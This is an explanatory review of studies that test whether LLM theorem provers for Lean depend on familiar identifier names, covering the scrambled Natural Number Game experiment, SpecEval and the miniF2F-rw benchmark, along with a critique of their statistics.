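# Do LLM theorem provers depend on familiar names? Evidence from renaming identifiers

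## What names do in a formal proof, and what renaming can test

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. People have been slowly writing such proofs by hand for decades. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write them. By 2026, the best of these models solve benchmark problems that nearly every system failed to solve in 2024. An LLM prover is any language model used to write formal proofs, whether it was built for that purpose or is a general model.

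Identifiers are the names of variables, hypotheses, functions, definitions and theorems in formal text. People choose names that others can understand, so an identifier often carries information that is not in the formal definitions, called a semantic cue. The program that checks a proof does not use these cues. A language model very likely does, because it has learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The open question is how much of its success depends on familiar names and on proofs it saw in training, rather than on working from the definitions it is given.

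The obvious experiment is to run the model again after consistent renaming, which replaces each identifier with the same new one wherever it occurs and leaves the logic unchanged. Renaming is called obfuscation when the new names are uninformative or misleading. The checker rejects a wrong proof under any names, but the experiment can help predict how well a prover will handle new mathematics. New mathematics brings new definitions, and a prover that needs familiar names may do worse there than its scores suggest.

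### How Lean checks a proof

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which the user writes a statement and then a proof of it. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual task for a model. The model is given the theorem's name, its variables and assumptions, and the proposition to prove, followed by the placeholder `sorry`, which it has to replace with a proof.

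Most proofs consist of tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal, or whatever remains to be proved. The tactic `rw`, short for rewrite, takes an equation and replaces its left side with its right side in the goal. `induction` splits a claim about all natural numbers into a claim about zero and a step from each number to the next. `rfl` finishes a goal of the form "this equals itself". A proof can also cite a lemma, an already proved statement, by its name. The main source of lemmas is Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them generated automatically.

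Lean's language reference explains that each tactic produces a term, which is an expression in a small core language, and that a minimal program called the kernel checks that term. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste a user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel checks a theorem by working out which statement the term proves and comparing it with the statement the user wrote. If the two agree, the theorem enters the environment, a table from names to declarations, where later proofs can look it up.

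### What the benchmarks measure

Two collections of competition problems have served as the standard tests. miniF2F has 488 problems, which *Live Lean Triathlon* classes as high-school level, though the hardest come from the International Mathematical Olympiad. PutnamBench now has 672 problems in Lean, taken from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. When Tsoukalas (2024), one of its makers, presented it to Lean users in July 2024, the methods tried had together solved one of 640 Lean problems.

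Both tests now leave little room for improvement. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the July release note for a free model of that name, reports 100% on both halves of miniF2F and 587 of 672 problems solved on PutnamBench. In August, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) solved all 672. The Lean project's public leaderboard, lean-eval, uses harder theorems, most of which have a published informal proof but no formal one. Axiom Prover led its ranking in November 2026 with 264 solved.

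The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a prover solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Leanstral's PutnamBench figure is a pass@8, and it depends heavily on how many tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt may use. Mistral AI counted 44 solved problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with a limit of 4 million.

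For the newest systems, even k is hard to define. A reply in a Lean forum thread started by Xue (2026) argued that a model which compiles its draft, reads the error message and tries again has no well-defined number of attempts. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, at an average cost of about $74, and Logical Intelligence reran the unsolved problems with increasingly large budgets. A comparison of a prover's scores before and after renaming has to keep the retry procedure and budgets the same.

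### One theorem under two sets of names

The Natural Number Game is a teaching game in which the player builds up arithmetic in Lean from almost nothing. It defines its own natural numbers, with `0` and a function `succ` that gives the next number, and it starts addition off with two equations:

```
add_zero (a : ℕ)   : a + 0 = a
add_succ (a b : ℕ) : a + succ b = succ (a + b)
```

Neither equation covers a zero on the left. That 0 + n = n is a separate theorem, and it needs induction. In the game's source, the level *zero_add* states and proves it as follows, once the hints to the player are out of the way:

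```
Statement zero_add (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with d hd
  · rw [add_zero]
    rfl
  · rw [add_succ]
    rw [hd]
    rfl
```

The two dots mark the two cases. In the second, `hd` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that 0 + d = d.

Now give every defined name a nonsense string. Let ℕ become `Vok`, 0 become `qel`, `succ` become `brin` and the plus sign become `tarp`. (Lean lets a user declare a word as an operator that stands between its arguments.) The starting equations become `mipt` and `zuft`, and the theorem itself `hask`:

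```
mipt (a : Vok)   : a tarp qel = a
zuft (a b : Vok) : a tarp brin b = brin (a tarp b)

Statement hask (n : Vok) : qel tarp n = n := by
  induction n with d hd
  · rw [mipt]
    rfl
  · rw [zuft]
    rw [hd]
    rfl
```

Following the goal through both versions shows that each command does the same thing in each.

| Step | Goal under the game's names | Goal under nonsense names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `0 + n = n` | `qel tarp n = n` |
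| Zero case | `0 + 0 = 0` | `qel tarp qel = qel` |
| after `rw [add_zero]` / `rw [mipt]` | `0 = 0` | `qel = qel` |
| after `rfl` | case proved | case proved |
| Successor case | `0 + succ d = succ d` | `qel tarp brin d = brin d` |
| after `rw [add_succ]` / `rw [zuft]` | `succ (0 + d) = succ d` | `brin (qel tarp d) = brin d` |
| after `rw [hd]` | `succ d = succ d` | `brin d = brin d` |
| after `rfl` | case proved | case proved |

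Failures carry over too. Lovett Software's version of the tutorial warns that the last two rewrites do not work in the opposite order, because `0 + d` appears in the goal only after `add_succ` has done its work. With `zuft` and `hd` the wrong order fails at the same point and for the same reason. (Both listings are in the game's own dialect. Ordinary Lean's `rw` tries `rfl` by itself, so there the closing `rfl` gives an error, a puzzle that Joseph O (2022), in *No refl?*, brought to the Lean forum.)

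The version with familiar names is easier for a person. Anyone who reads `0 + n = n` knows that it is true before thinking about a proof. A reader can't tell whether `qel tarp n = n` is true without working with `mipt` and `zuft` or noticing that those two equations look like something familiar.

### Bound variables, and everything else

The listing above does not rename `n`, `d` or `hd`. The variables `n` and `d` and the hypothesis `hd` have local names, which mean nothing outside the proof. Changing such names is called alpha-renaming, and logicians have long treated two texts that differ only in this way as the same text. Lean's kernel does too. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it stores a bound variable as a number that counts outwards from where the variable is used to where it was introduced. In a function of five arguments a, b, c, d and e, a mention of e is number 0 because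 e was introduced last. The kernel keeps the names only so that Lean can display the expression to people.

Names of definitions, operators and lemmas work differently because the kernel uses them to look up declarations in the environment. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* point out that a proof term that relies on `add_succ` contains that name, not a copy of the lemma's proof. Consistent renaming changes the declaration's name and every reference to it together, so each lookup finds the same declaration as before and each comparison gives the same result. The new names must be legal and must not collide, since the kernel refuses a declaration whose name is already in the environment. Some built-in declarations need extra care. For example, the kernel can have special arithmetic for Lean's own natural numbers, and some tactics search for particular declarations by name.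 The game avoids the arithmetic problem by defining its own numbers.

Nothing in this process requires names to be accurate. If the theorem above were named `zero_mul`, the kernel would still accept it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a minimal checker does not protect against logically sound declarations designed to fool a human reader.

The two kinds of renaming test different things. Turning `n` into `u` and `hd` into `h7` removes almost no information, because `0`, `+`, `succ` and ℕ are all still there and the statement is still plainly about adding zero. Turning `+` into `tarp` removes the familiar sign that the statement is about addition. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) prints the prompt it used to have a GPT model rename statements. The prompt allows new names only for variables and hypotheses, and it tells the model to keep the theorem's own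 name. That is a reasonable choice for studying small changes of wording, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the mathematical vocabulary disappeared.

### Three ways a name can help a model

A familiar name lets a model use known facts about the object. A model that reads ℕ and `+` has been trained on thousands of pages about the natural numbers. It can assume the theorem is true, expect induction to work, and guess which intermediate statements will be useful, though it still has to build the proof. Mathematicians rely on the same kind of knowledge, which can also help catch errors in formal statements. Logical Intelligence gave Aleph the English text of each Putnam problem as well as the Lean version, and Aleph found 28 problems whose Lean statement did not match the English. With nonsense names and no English text, Aleph would have had nothing to compare the Lean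 statements with. Familiar names can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a model that relies on the usual meaning of the minus sign will try to prove false statements.

A name can also let the model cite a library lemma from memory. Mathlib already contains `zero_add`, so in ordinary Lean the whole proof above shrinks to `exact zero_add n`, if the model can produce the name. It can often guess well. The game's level *addition* says that mathematicians might call such a fact "Lemma 2.1", whereas computer scientists call it `add_zero` because the name gives the answer to "x add zero", and Mathlib's naming rules follow the same practice throughout the library. The model doesn't always need to remember a name, though. The tactic `simp`, which another of the game's levels, also titled *addition*, describes as "`rw` on steroids", tries every lemma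 with a certain tag without the user naming any.

A name may also identify a problem whose proof was in the training data. PutnamBench labels its theorems by year and problem number, such as `putnam_1988_b1`. One of the theorems Axiom Prover has solved on Lean's leaderboard is named `wang_zahl_kakeya_dimH`, after the two mathematicians who proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Benchmark makers try to limit contamination, which is the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data. Tsoukalas said that PutnamBench would publish no formal proofs for this reason, but informal solutions to Putnam problems are in print. A model that remembers one still has to turn it into Lean, which can take a lot of work, but it doesn't have to find the idea of the proof.

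People who say that a prover "depends on names" may mean that a name helps it recall that a fact is true (addition is commutative, for example), that Mathlib has a lemma for that fact, or a stored proof. The model has memorised the answer only in the last case. The first two are ordinary mathematical knowledge and are less worrying.

### What a change in the score can show

If r is a consistent renaming, a text P proves a statement S exactly when r(P) proves r(S). The valid proofs of the two statements therefore match one to one, and the renamed problem is logically no harder than the original. If a prover solves S more often than r(S), by more than chance variation between runs would explain, the difference comes from how the prover uses the names. A prover has success invariance if it solves equivalent statements with equal probability, so a reliable difference in either direction shows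 that it lacks this property.

A drop in score after renaming can have several causes, which the score alone does not distinguish. Suppose that a model proves 80 of 100 theorems under their normal names and 50 after obfuscation. It may have relied on memorised proofs for the other 30, or on general facts about the objects that it can no longer connect to them. It may also have relied on citing lemmas by name. If the experimenter renames the library and does not list the new names in the prompt, the model cannot work out what `add_comm` is now called, and neither could a mathematician. Random strings are also harder to copy. They usually break into more tokens than words do, and a single wrong character gives Lean an unknown identifier, so an otherwise good proof fails.

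Further comparisons can separate these explanations. The model cannot have memorised proofs of theorems that people wrote after its training ended, so if performance falls by the same amount on those, memorisation explains little of it. Listing the renamed lemmas in the prompt makes up for the model's lost ability to cite them from memory. Using ordinary words with the wrong meaning as the new names, instead of random strings, removes the semantic cues but keeps the text easy to copy. Alpha-renaming leaves the mathematical vocabulary unchanged, so lost knowledge of the objects cannot explain a fall after it. Such a fall points to sensitivity to the exact wording, which could come from memorised text or from a model that is easily disrupted by small changes.

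An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. The renaming may have been too weak, because it left in place the operators, a telling theorem name, or an English statement alongside the Lean one. The measure may also be too coarse. If a model's chance of success per attempt falls from 60% to 30% on every problem, pass@8 falls only from 99.9% to 94.2%, which a test with a few dozen problems could easily miss. The average can also stay the same when the model fails on some theorems it used to prove but proves others it used to fail on.

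Even with a strong renaming and a fine measure, a harder problem remains, because renaming preserves structure, and structure can be familiar too. Whatever their names, `mipt` and `zuft` still give the textbook definition of addition. A model may recognise them, recall the standard induction proof, and write it out with the new names. That takes some skill at matching patterns, but the model has not found the proof by reasoning from the definitions. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tests models on the whole Natural Number Game with its names scrambled, and concedes that strong models may be able to produce proofs this way. Li suggests that a more rigorous test would need entirely new, non-standard axioms, which have no familiar original to recognise.

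## The Natural Number Game with its names scrambled

Li, of St Anne's College, Oxford, ran a nearly pure renaming experiment on formal proofs. The four-page paper appeared in May 2026 in the symposium proceedings of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Li replaced the names in the Natural Number Game with increasingly random strings and had five language models prove the same theorems under each set of names. Li reports that accuracy fell for two general-purpose models and stayed the same for three reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Li also reports that all five took longer to reply, but the paper's statistics support only part of these findings.

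Li argues that the usual benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find the right lemma in a large library, a skill that doesn't help in a new area of mathematics that has no library yet. Li thinks such an area requires "Architectural Reasoning", which means building formal proofs only from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems of a closed theory, with a limited set of tactics. A model that works this way doesn't use the meanings of names, outside libraries such as Mathlib, or powerful tactics such as `simp` and `linarith`, which automate many steps.

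Li considers this ability necessary for AI that discovers theorems. That is debatable, because mathematicians often give a new object a name that recalls an old one, and the analogy suggests what to prove next. But a prover that could work only by analogy would struggle whenever the analogy failed, so the ability seems worth measuring whether or not it is necessary.

### Sixty-eight theorems and no library

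The game suits this purpose because Mathlib's lemmas do not apply to its natural numbers, which rest only on the Peano axioms, the standard starting assumptions of arithmetic. Its theorems are also short, so everything a player has proved so far fits in one prompt. Li extracted 68 problems from eight of the game's modules. Five cover addition, multiplication and powers, two of them at a more advanced level, and the other three cover implication, algorithms and the relation ≤. The paper doesn't list the problems, so it's unclear whether they include a level that asks the player, as a joke, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Alexander Bentkamp mentioned on the Lean forum in July 2025. If Li kept it, every model presumably failed it under every set of names, which would lower each score by 1.5 percentage points without changing the differences between scores.

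Each prompt contained the definitions and axioms, the theorems from earlier in the game, the theorem to prove and a list of available tactics. The model had to return a plan in ordinary language and a Lean proof, and Li checked the proof with Lean. The model received no error messages and had no second try. The paper doesn't say whether Li rejected proofs that used unlisted tactics but were accepted by Lean.

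The prompt includes the earlier theorems under their new names, so a drop in the score cannot result from the model having no way to know the lemma names. It can still result from the model miscopying them.

Li queried five models five times per theorem at six levels of scrambling. Each model made 340 attempts per level and 2,040 in all, for a total of 10,200. Li classes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as general models, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialist in formal proof, as reasoning models. Li accessed all five through APIs and left out Goedel-Prover-V2, another specialist, because running it would have required a computing cluster.

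The game's problems are not hard by current standards. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (Norman and Avigad, 2025) presents a program that searches exhaustively for a proof term and has no built-in knowledge of numbers, or even of equality. It proved 84% of the game's problems in a total of 51 seconds. The program works on Lean's underlying terms, where the spelling of a name makes no difference. A prover can therefore solve most of the game without knowing what addition is, and without much of what people usually mean by reasoning. This makes a high score on the scrambled game weak evidence that a model could handle new mathematics, though a large drop from its unscrambled score would still be informative.

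### How the scrambling works

A noise level λ controls the scrambling. Li used six values, from 0 (the original game) to 1 (completely random names) in steps of 0.2, and converted each into a probability P = λ^2.5. Each name then goes through three operations in order. The first replaces each character, with probability P, with a random one from a pool of ASCII characters and Unicode symbols that Lean accepts. The second inserts new characters with probability 0.4P. The third deletes characters with probability 0.3P but always leaves at least one.

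The insertion and deletion rates keep the names at about their original length, as Li intended. At P = 1, insertion lengthens an eight-character name to 11.2 characters on average, and deletion then shortens it to 7.8.

| Noise level λ | Substitution, P | Insertion, 0.4P | Deletion, 0.3P | Substitutions expected in 8 characters | Chance of no substitution in 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
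| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.572 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8 | 0% |

The last column is (1 − P)^8. The lemma name `add_succ` has eight characters, so at λ = 0.4 substitution leaves it unchanged about 43% of the time, and all three operations together leave it unchanged about 24% of the time. A prompt at that level contains both intact names and names with one or two typing errors. Li expected models to stop recognising names fastest at low rates, and chose the exponent 2.5 to put more of the levels there.

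These figures treat P as a separate chance for each character, as Li describes it, but the software may have behaved differently. Li used nlpaug, a library whose random-character tool imitates typing errors. Its documentation defines the rate as a percentage of the characters in each word and lists a separate setting for the minimum number of characters to change. With a minimum of one, every name would contain an error even at λ = 0.2. The paper doesn't give the setting, which hardly matters at λ = 1 but matters a good deal at lower values, where it affects how many names are scrambled.

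Li scrambles the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* does almost the reverse, renaming only variables and hypotheses. Li's tactics keep their names, so even at λ = 1 the name `induction` is a strong hint about what kind of theory the model is working in.

### What the accuracy figures support

Li plotted the share of correct proofs at every noise level but printed only p-values, and did not state how far any model's score fell. The p-values come from a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between a model's average scores at the six noise levels with the spread among the five runs at each level. The p-value is the probability of differences at least that large if the noise level had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

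| Model | Li's grouping | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | mathematical, with reasoning | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy clearly depended on the names. The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker, because Li ran five accuracy tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01. GPT-4o's p-value of 0.024 is above that.

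An ANOVA also doesn't show which way the scores moved. A steady decline, a dip at one middle level, or a rise can each produce a small p-value. Li describes a significant drop for λ above 0, but the direction must come from the plotted averages. Directly comparing the original names with fully random ones would have fitted the question better and been more likely to detect a real fall.

The abstract's claim that reasoning models "maintain the same accuracy" has the least support. A non-significant result means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference, and this experiment could easily have missed one. Suppose a model proves every theorem with probability 70% under the normal names and 65% under any scrambled ones. Its score on a run of 68 theorems would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of five to six percentage points. An ANOVA on six levels with five runs each would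 reach p < 0.05 only about one time in five. If the true fall were ten points, the test would still miss it about one time in three. (The test would detect a fall more often if the model always proved some theorems and never proved others, because its runs would then vary less.) To show that accuracy is the same, Li would have had to choose a difference too small to matter, perhaps three points, and show that the data exclude anything larger.

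The p-values also don't establish that the two groups differ. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o isn't necessarily significant just because GPT-5's p-value (0.086) is above 0.05 and GPT-4o's (0.024) is below it. Li would need to test whether noise changed one group's scores more than the other's, and the paper doesn't include such a test.

Even if a larger experiment found such a gap, it would still be unclear whether training in long reasoning caused it. The experiment compares only two models with three others, and the models come from different companies and differ in age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also write a long chain of thought when the user switches that on, and Li doesn't say which setting the experiment used. The prompt encouraged every model to reason step by step and asked for a written plan, so the "general" models were also reasoning before they answered.

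Another weakness is that all five runs use the same 68 theorems and probably, at each noise level, the same random strings. If the string for addition happened to contain a symbol that models copy badly, they would do worse on nearly every theorem at that level in all five runs, and the ANOVA would count this as an effect of noise. Using several independent scramblings at each level would guard against this.

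Similar problems arise in studies of program code. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tests tools that revise code, and keeps only the tasks for which a tool gets at least one of ten answers to the original version right. This filter keeps tasks the tool can't solve from diluting the comparison, but it can also make renaming look more harmful than it is. A tool that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing the filter. Ten fresh attempts at the same task would then all fail 35% of the time, which looks like damage from renaming unless the experimenter also reruns the original. Li avoided this problem by keeping every theorem, regardless of how well the model did on it.

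### Why the replies took longer

The results for response time are much clearer. Every model slowed down, and chance variation between runs cannot explain it. Li calls the slowdown a "universal latency tax" and suggests that, without familiar names, a model must search harder or rebuild the logical context internally. Li concludes that Architectural Reasoning takes extra computing time.

Scrambled names could also slow responses simply because they take more tokens to write. A language model writes one token at a time, so its response time depends mostly on how many tokens it writes. The software that splits text into tokens keeps common words and word fragments whole, so `add_succ` might take three tokens. A random string of eight letters, digits and Unicode symbols could take eight or more, because a rare symbol may need several. If a chain of thought mentions names 300 times and each mention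 takes five extra tokens, that adds 1,500 tokens, or 15 seconds at 100 tokens per second, without any extra reasoning. Li plotted the average times on a scale from 0 to 200 seconds, where 15 seconds would be easy to see.

Another difficulty is that Li measured time from sending the query to receiving the reply, which includes network delays and any wait on the company's servers. Those delays vary with demand. If Li ran one noise level in the morning and another in a busy afternoon, the difference in traffic would look like an effect of the names. A tiny p-value doesn't rule this out, because the test accounts only for random variation, and a busy afternoon slows all the queries run in it. Running the levels in random order would have prevented this problem.

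Token counts would have been a better measure than seconds, and counts of reasoning steps better still. Li's analysis included the length of the written proof plans, but the paper reports no result for it. Using ordinary words as the new names would also help. If `add_succ` became something like `green_chair`, the token count would hardly change, and any remaining slowdown would be harder to attribute to spelling.

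Still, the models probably reasoned for at least somewhat longer, since a reader who can't see that a statement is about addition has more to work out. If so, reasoning models such as GPT-5 may have proved as many theorems as before because they could use extra tokens to make sense of the unfamiliar names. Under a strict token limit, the same dependence on names might lower accuracy instead, much as Leanstral's score on PutnamBench fell sharply when Mistral AI cut its token budget. Accuracy without a token limit is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on names.

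### Did the models recognise arithmetic?

Li says the main limitation of the test is that renaming leaves familiar structure intact. The full game has much more of this structure than the two equations for addition. Multiplication has a similar pair, a × 0 = 0 and a × succ b = a × b + a, and powers follow the same pattern with multiplication in place of addition. Three operations, each built by repeating the one before, look like arithmetic under any names. In the later modules, the prompt also lists earlier theorems, including one that the order of two arguments makes no difference.

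Li replies that no model tried to translate the scrambled terms back into their original meaning or mentioned Peano's theory. This is weak evidence. The paper doesn't describe how Li checked thousands of responses. For GPT-5, Li probably had little to check beyond the plan and the proof, since OpenAI doesn't release that model's full chain of thought. A model can also use a familiar pattern without naming it.

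Models seem able to recognise some problems even from badly damaged text. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) garbled or removed parts of programming and mathematics problems until a person could not have understood them and key instructions were missing. Every model tested still solved some, but the effect did not appear on problems published after the models' training data ended. The models most likely filled in the missing instructions from copies of the problems in their training data. The solutions to the Natural Number Game are also public, in its source code, so models could have memorised them too.

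Comparing a model's proofs with the game's published solutions might help show whether it memorized them. A theorem like 0 + n = n has more or less one sensible proof with these tactics, so a match is little evidence of memorization. Longer theorems allow more choices, such as which variable to use for induction or in what order to apply two lemmas. If a model's proofs of the scrambled theorems kept making the same arbitrary choices as the published solutions, that would suggest memorization. If they often differed, the model would have done at least some of the work itself.

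### Names with typing errors

Li also noticed that partial scrambling "occasionally degrades performance more than total obfuscation", and calls this a "Reasoning Uncanny Valley", after the theory that almost-human robots disturb people more than obviously mechanical ones. Li suggests that leftover fragments of a name distract the model from the structure.

Chance alone could make a partly scrambled level score below the fully scrambled one. If all five levels of scrambling did the same damage, random variation would decide which scored lowest, and for each model there would be a four in five chance that at least one partly scrambled level scored below full scrambling. Li doesn't report a test of whether any dip was larger than chance would produce.

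If the dip is real, a simple copying error could cause it. A model that sees `adq_succ` in the prompt may write the familiar `add_succ` in its proof, and Lean will reject the unknown name. A string of random symbols doesn't resemble a familiar name, so it wouldn't cause this error. Li raises a similar possibility in asking whether heavier noise reduces hallucinations that come from familiar naming conventions. This would be easy to check, because Lean gives different errors for an unknown identifier and a rewrite that doesn't apply, but the paper doesn't break down the errors by type.

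Research on program code only loosely supports the idea of distracting names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which misleading or shuffled variable names harmed older models from the CodeBERT family more than random strings did. Its own case study, on Claude Opus 4.6, found that wrong but plausible names survived when the model reconstructed obfuscated code. In both cases the names suggested a false meaning. Whatever a model can still read in a partly scrambled `add_succ` is correct, so one might expect it to help.

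### The precedent from programming

Li introduces the experiment by saying that a study on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, showed that renaming variables measurably harms code generation. The cited paper, *SpecEval* (Ma, Shangru Li and colleagues, 2024), doesn't support this. It tested how well six models handled formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does, and did not ask them to write programs. Its 204 Java programs came from three collections, none of which was LiveCodeBench.

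In separate tasks, the model judged whether a specification was correct, chose the best of four, filled in a missing part, and wrote specifications from scratch. Ma and colleagues then repeated every task with changed versions of the programs and matching specifications. In one version, they replaced each variable and method name with five random letters or digits.

| Model | Judging: original → random names | Choosing: original → random names | Filling in: original → random names |
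|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.4% → 77.0% | 89.7% → 81.4% | 41.2% → 35.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.7% → 63.2% | 67.6% → 54.9% | 34.3% → 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 57.4% → 55.9% | 61.3% → 61.3% | 29.9% → 27.5% |
| CodeLlama | 57.8% → 61.3% | 31.4% → 24.5% | 21.1% → 19.6% |
| Llama 2 | 50.0% → 56.4% | 30.9% → 25.5% | 10.8% → 10.3% |
| Magicoder | 44.1% → 60.3% | 39.7% → 48.0% | 29.4% → 37.3% |

Performance fell in 11 of these 18 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one. GPT-4, the strongest model, did worse on all three tasks, while Magicoder did better on all three. When the models wrote specifications from scratch, all six produced a larger share of the reference specifications with random names. But the same happened when the only change was swapping two neighbouring statements that didn't depend on each other, so the names can't have been the reason.

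Ma and colleagues mainly measure the effect of these changes by the share of programs a model gets right in only one of the two versions, out of those it gets right in at least one, so gains and losses both count. By an average of this and similar measures, random names had the largest effect of the five changes on four of the six models. On the filling-in task, GPT-4's share was 16.5% with random names and 5.7% with swapped statements. On the judging task, GPT-3.5's share was about 36% with either change.

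In one example, a program that computes squares, CodeLlama filled in a missing condition correctly with the original names, but with random names it copied a condition from a few lines earlier that began the same way. GPT-3.5 got both versions right. *SpecEval* is good evidence that names affect what models do with formal text about programs, which is a reasonable motive for Li's experiment. It doesn't show a general loss of accuracy, and it has no bearing on LiveCodeBench.

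### Newer models

Li's five models came out in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger provers have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published their results on the scrambled game. Some may well prove every feasible level under any names, and their accuracy scores would then be the same with or without scrambling. An experimenter could still compare how many tokens the proofs took, or test the provers on a less familiar theory.

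Li proposes a follow-up experiment that lets the models see Lean's error messages and try again, as the leading systems now do. A model that miscopied a random string could then correct it, so any remaining difference would be more likely to come from lost meaning than from copying errors.

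## Competition problems restated in equivalent forms

Only one of Li's five models was built for formal proof, and the theorems were easy. In May 2026, Krzysztof Olejniczak of Oxford and colleagues published *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, a larger test of specialised provers on competition mathematics. They restated the 488 problems of miniF2F in 5,726 equivalent forms, and every prover they tried solved a smaller share of the restated problems than of the originals. Most restatements changed the algebra but not the names, so the experiment shows that provers depend on how a problem is written but gives little evidence about names.

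The restated collection is called miniF2F-rw. Olejniczak and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 versions of each problem using a mixture of changes, such as swapping the sides of an equation, writing x² as x · x, or turning a statement about divisibility into one about remainders. They instructed it to leave the names of variables and hypotheses unchanged at this stage. They then had GPT-5.4 rename the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of each problem's variants. That left more than 7,500 statements. They threw out variants that had become needlessly complicated (one wrote 1 as the factorial of 0) or too easy, and kept those they could prove equivalent to the original.

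### What counts as the same problem

All the provers in the main experiment are whole-proof provers, which write a complete proof in one pass from the text of the statement. Given a statement T, such a prover writes each possible proof t with some probability p(t | T). Its success probability is the total for the proofs that Lean accepts:

s(T) = Σ p(t | T), summed over every t that proves T

If a model writes one of three proofs of a statement T with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and Lean accepts only the first two, then the model's probability of success, s(T), is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Success invariance requires that s(T) = s(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent. Olejniczak and colleagues estimated s from 64 attempts at each statement, or 32 for reasoning models.

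Logical equivalence is too broad a standard for restating problems. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without the other. Allowing every Lean tactic as a rewriting is also too broad, since `suffices` lets a user who can already prove the goal replace it with any other statement. Under either standard, success invariance would require a prover to succeed as often on Fermat's Last Theorem as on 1 + 1 = 2. It is therefore useful only for a limited set of rewritings that preserve what makes the problem hard.

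Olejniczak and colleagues deal with this by splitting each proof of equivalence, or certificate, into small pieces. Their example is `mathd_algebra_405`, a problem about a finite set S of natural numbers, where `S.card` is the number of elements in S.

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption `h`: x is in S exactly when | 0 < x and x² + 4x + 4 < 20 | 0 < x and (x + 2)² < 20 |
| Goal | `S.card = 2` | `2 = S.card` |

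(S contains 1 and 2, because 3² and 4² are below 20 and 5² is not.) The certificate has two lemmas. `cond_1` derives the variant's assumption from the original's, which takes some algebra. `goal_to_goal` derives the original's goal from the variant's, which only means turning an equation around. Without its type annotations, the rest of the certificate is three lines:

```
have aug_0 := cond_1 S h
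have aug_goal := mathd_algebra_405_v2 S aug_0
exact goal_to_goal S aug_goal
```

The first line obtains the variant's assumption, the second applies the variant as though it were proved, and the third converts the result. The variant's proof is a `sorry`, so the certificate shows only that a proof of the variant would yield a proof of the original. A second certificate shows the converse.

The split prevents cheating because `goal_to_goal` does not include the assumption about S, so its proof cannot derive the size of S directly and has to use the variant's goal. This protection fails when both goals are plain calculations, which Lean can prove separately, so the manual check still matters.

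Olejniczak and colleagues tried to fill in the lemmas with a fixed list of tactics, then with up to eight attempts by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and then with some repairs by hand. This procedure favours variants whose connection to the original is easy to prove. Provers might therefore do worse on equivalent forms in general than on these.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the percentage of problems solved within eight attempts. The figure after each arrow is the average when all eight attempts go to one randomly chosen variant of each problem. miniF2F has 244 validation problems, which developers may use while building a model, and 244 test problems, which they are supposed to save for the final evaluation.

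| Prover | Chain of thought | Validation half: original → variant | Test half: original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | no | 57.7 → 51.6 | 51.7 → 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | no | 58.6 → 53.9 | 52.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | no | 78.4 → 71.1 | 61.7 → 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | yes | 78.1 → 75.9 | 71.0 → 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | yes | 81.1 → 79.5 | 74.6 → 72.9 |
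| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | yes | 73.4 → 70.9 | 68.2 → 66.5 |

The provers that reason first generally lost less. The exception was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which lost 2.5 points on the test half with a chain of thought and 2.0 without.

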